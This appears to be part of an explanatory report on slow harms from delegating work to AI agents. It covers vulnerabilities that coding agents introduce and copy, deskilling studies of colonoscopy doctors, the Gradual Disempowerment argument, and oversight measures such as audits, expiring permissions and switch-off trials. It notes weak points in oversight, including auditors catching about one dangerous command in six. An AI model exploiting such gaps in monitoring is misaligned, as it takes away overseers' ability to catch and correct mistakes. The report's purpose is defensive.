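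The tools found 484,366 new issues, and 22.7% of those the researchers could track were still there. Issues more than nine months old were about as likely to remain (22.8%) as those less than three months old (21.3%). If developers steadily found and fixed such issues, fewer of the old ones should have remained. This suggests that developers fix most issues early and largely overlook the rest, though the older issues may also come from different kinds of projects.

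These survival rates cover all types of issues, and about 89% of the issues were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but rarely do damage. Only 4.7% concerned security, and some of those were risky habits that no attacker could exploit yet. However, the assistants introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed, while they fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced. One assistant wrote a database query that could have let an attacker insert their own commands, and the query stayed in a Microsoft project for several weeks.

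Other research is more favourable to agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reversed Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones. Commits by the three agents in its analysis also preceded bug fixes less often than chance would predict. This is good evidence about defects that people notice, but people don't reverse or fix flaws they haven't noticed. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) looked directly for vulnerabilities in agents' proposed changes that had drawn no discussion, and found that 98.5% of these changes left the number of vulnerabilities unchanged. Most changes therefore seem harmless, but at that rate an agent that makes 1,000 changes a week could still raise or lower the number of vulnerabilities 15 times.

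An unnoticed flaw can also multiply. Coding agents read a project's existing files before writing new ones, and *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) warns that each vulnerability can become a template for more. If agents copied every flawed passage once a month, one flaw would become eight after three months. The real rate is unknown, but any copying makes the number of flaws grow faster than the simple formula implies.

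### Doctors who worked with AI

A person's loss of skill shows only when they work without help. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after.

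Before the tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, the figure was 22.4% (145 of 648). This drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Detection fell by about a fifth. If the shop's chance of undoing a mistake in time fell by the same proportion, from 0.95 to 0.76, the expected loss in the earlier example would rise from $5.48 to about $24 per action, even if the agent made no more mistakes than before.

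The study cannot show that AI caused the decline. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani suggests that this workload could explain the result. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study lacks data on how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas per patient did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients,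 a smaller share than before AI was introduced. That difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that something besides the doctors' unaided skill may have changed.

A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after its removal. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients at first, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and the difference between the first and last phases could be due to chance.

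The two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are hard to reconcile with a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but they don't rule out a smaller one, and the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

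Experiments outside medicine have also found that people perform worse after losing access to AI. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. In one, 1,222 people solved short arithmetic and reading tasks. Those who lost an AI assistant after about ten minutes then solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had one. In another, nearly 1,000 school students could practise mathematics with a chatbot. Their practice grades were 48% higher than other students', but they scored 17% lower in an exam without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles, though people who struggled may have been more likely to ask for help.

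The evidence closest to the shop's case, however, suggests that AI assistance can improve workers' skills. Riva and colleagues cite a study of 5,172 customer support workers who resolved 15% more issues per hour with an AI assistant and kept part of that gain when the system was down. But the assistant suggested replies to people who were still handling the conversations. An employee who only approves an agent's finished replies gets less practice.

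### When taking a task back becomes impractical

A shop can also lose the employees who know how to answer its messages. Suppose a shop needed two employees to answer 400 messages a day before it gave all the replies to an agent. It then moves one of them to the warehouse and does not replace the other when they leave. A year later, the shop can still revoke the agent's access in a minute, but nobody is available to answer the next day's messages. If hiring and training take three months, the shop will probably keep the agent even if its replies get worse.

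Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that whole societies could lose control gradually, without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces people, that need weakens. Companies that keep strict human oversight lose business to those that do not, and companies and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could become "effectively irreversible".

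Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed the profits from AI to support people who lose their jobs, those people would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. They compare this with states that live on oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a later defence of the argument, says that people who would fix one part of society by relying on another overlook that all the parts come to need humans less at the same time.

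Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes the processes that reinforce the decline but omits those that would counteract it. People organise, protest and change their minds, often before the change they fear has arrived. This is a strong objection to the idea that a society would gradually become powerless without resisting. But resistance depends on people noticing what they are losing, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the economy to look healthy for much of the decline.

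*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* values the paper mainly for showing how competition contributes to the more familiar dangers of AI systems having the wrong goals and a few people gaining too much power. In this view, if AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, the owners could foresee the problem and take tasks back. Competition makes this harder, because a company that does so alone has higher costs than its rivals.

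No data yet show an irreversible loss of human influence, so warnings of one are forecasts. The claim that an organisation can lose the practical ability to take a task back from AI requires far fewer assumptions. *Vibe Coding* (2026) gives an example from software. If companies stop hiring junior developers today, they will have no senior ones in five to ten years. More money would not quickly reverse that decision, because new developers need years to gain the missing experience.

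### Why grading single actions misses these harms

A reviewer could in principle catch a security flaw, because a particular code change introduces it, but no single action causes dependence or loss of skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, observes that each act of delegation may be reasonable even though together they erode the skill. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as a risk that no single agent or event causes.

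Limiting an agent's running total of expected loss does not prevent employees from losing practice, which happens even if every reply is perfect. Under the expected-loss formula, a perfect reply has a loss of zero, so 100,000 perfect replies also add up to zero.

The tiers also go out of date. If the employee who corrects wrong prices leaves and nobody else learns the task, price changes belong in a stricter tier, even though the agent and the tool have not changed. Unlike other slow harms, this one reduces the ability to undo mistakes.

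### Sampling and audits

The most direct way to detect mistakes sooner is to check a random sample of the agent's work. If a mistake affects 1% of replies, an auditor must read about 300 to have a 95% chance of encountering it, which takes 15 days at 20 replies a day. But the auditor also has to recognise the mistake. Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in six, even early in a session. An auditor who did no better would need to read about 1,800 replies over 90 days, and so would find the descaling problem no sooner than the leaks revealed it. The shop can measure how often its auditor recognises mistakes by planting known ones in the sample, and can improve that rate by giving the auditor the manual.

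Automated audits have better support for code. Standard scanning tools found every issue that Liu and colleagues counted, so developers could have found the same issues on the day they entered the code. When the researchers checked 99 of the reported issues by hand, about 86% were real. The study does not show how many flaws the tools missed, so a scan that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds a flaw.

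### Early indicators

Indicators can supplement audits of the agent's work by tracking what people are still able to do. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major company decisions that AI makes and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. These are proposals, and nobody knows what level should cause alarm. Hospitals have more experience with such measures. Zhou describes a programme at Stanford that reports each doctor's detection rate and works with those whose rates are low.

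When there are few cases, an indicator takes longer to show a decline. If one doctor's detection rate fell from 28% to 22% between two sets of 100 colonoscopies, the drop would be about as large as ordinary chance variation. Budzyń and colleagues needed data from four centres to detect a drop of that size, and they warned against drawing conclusions about individual doctors. A shop with two employees should therefore measure something less variable, such as how many minutes each takes to restore a backup.

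### Keeping people in practice

*AI as Teammate* recommends restoring the practice that AI displaced, which it calls straightforward in principle. The Polish study gives reason to doubt that this would work, because its doctors' detection rate fell even though they performed 648 of their 1,382 later colonoscopies without AI. If AI caused the decline, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

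How people use AI may matter more than how often they go without it. In the school experiment, a version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the loss. The shop could have employees write their own answer to some complaints before they see the agent's draft. Riva and colleagues recommend that people make the first attempt where their skills are still developing, but describe this as a proposal that needs testing.

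### Permissions that expire

An operator can make a permission expire after a set period unless someone renews it, as with the monthly authorisations for Terminal 3's payroll agent. People then have to decide whether to continue the permission, a decision they could keep postponing if it were permanent. Expiry can also limit hidden harm. If the descaling advice had needed renewal every 30 days, and reviewers had compared it with the manual, at most 30,000 customers would have received the wrong advice.

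Expiry dates on an AI agent's permissions help only because they prompt a review. People who approve 97% of permission prompts may renew permissions just as readily, and there is little direct evidence on whether expiry dates make them more careful. Renewal should therefore depend on a result, such as that of an audit from the past month. Expiry dates are also less effective once a shop depends on the agent to answer customers, because refusing to renew would leave those customers without replies.

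### Switching the agent off for a trial

The surest way to find out whether the shop can still work without its agent is to switch the agent off. The Norwegian trial took AI away from doctors on purpose, and system failures took it away from the customer support workers by accident. Both cases show that removing AI can measure what people retain, and neither found that users had become helpless. Riva and colleagues predict that teams will struggle more during outages if AI has replaced their own practice and documentation, but nobody has tested this yet.

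A trial would give the shop a clear answer. Two employees can answer about 480 messages in an eight-hour day, enough for the usual 400, while one can answer only 240. The trial should last a week, because staff can get through a single day by postponing difficult messages. The shop should hold the first trial soon after the agent starts, while the staff who used to answer messages are still there and the result can still affect whether the shop replaces them.

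A successful trial shows only that the shop can manage with the people it has now. If most other shops have stopped training people to answer customers, the shop may find nobody to hire when one of its two employees leaves.
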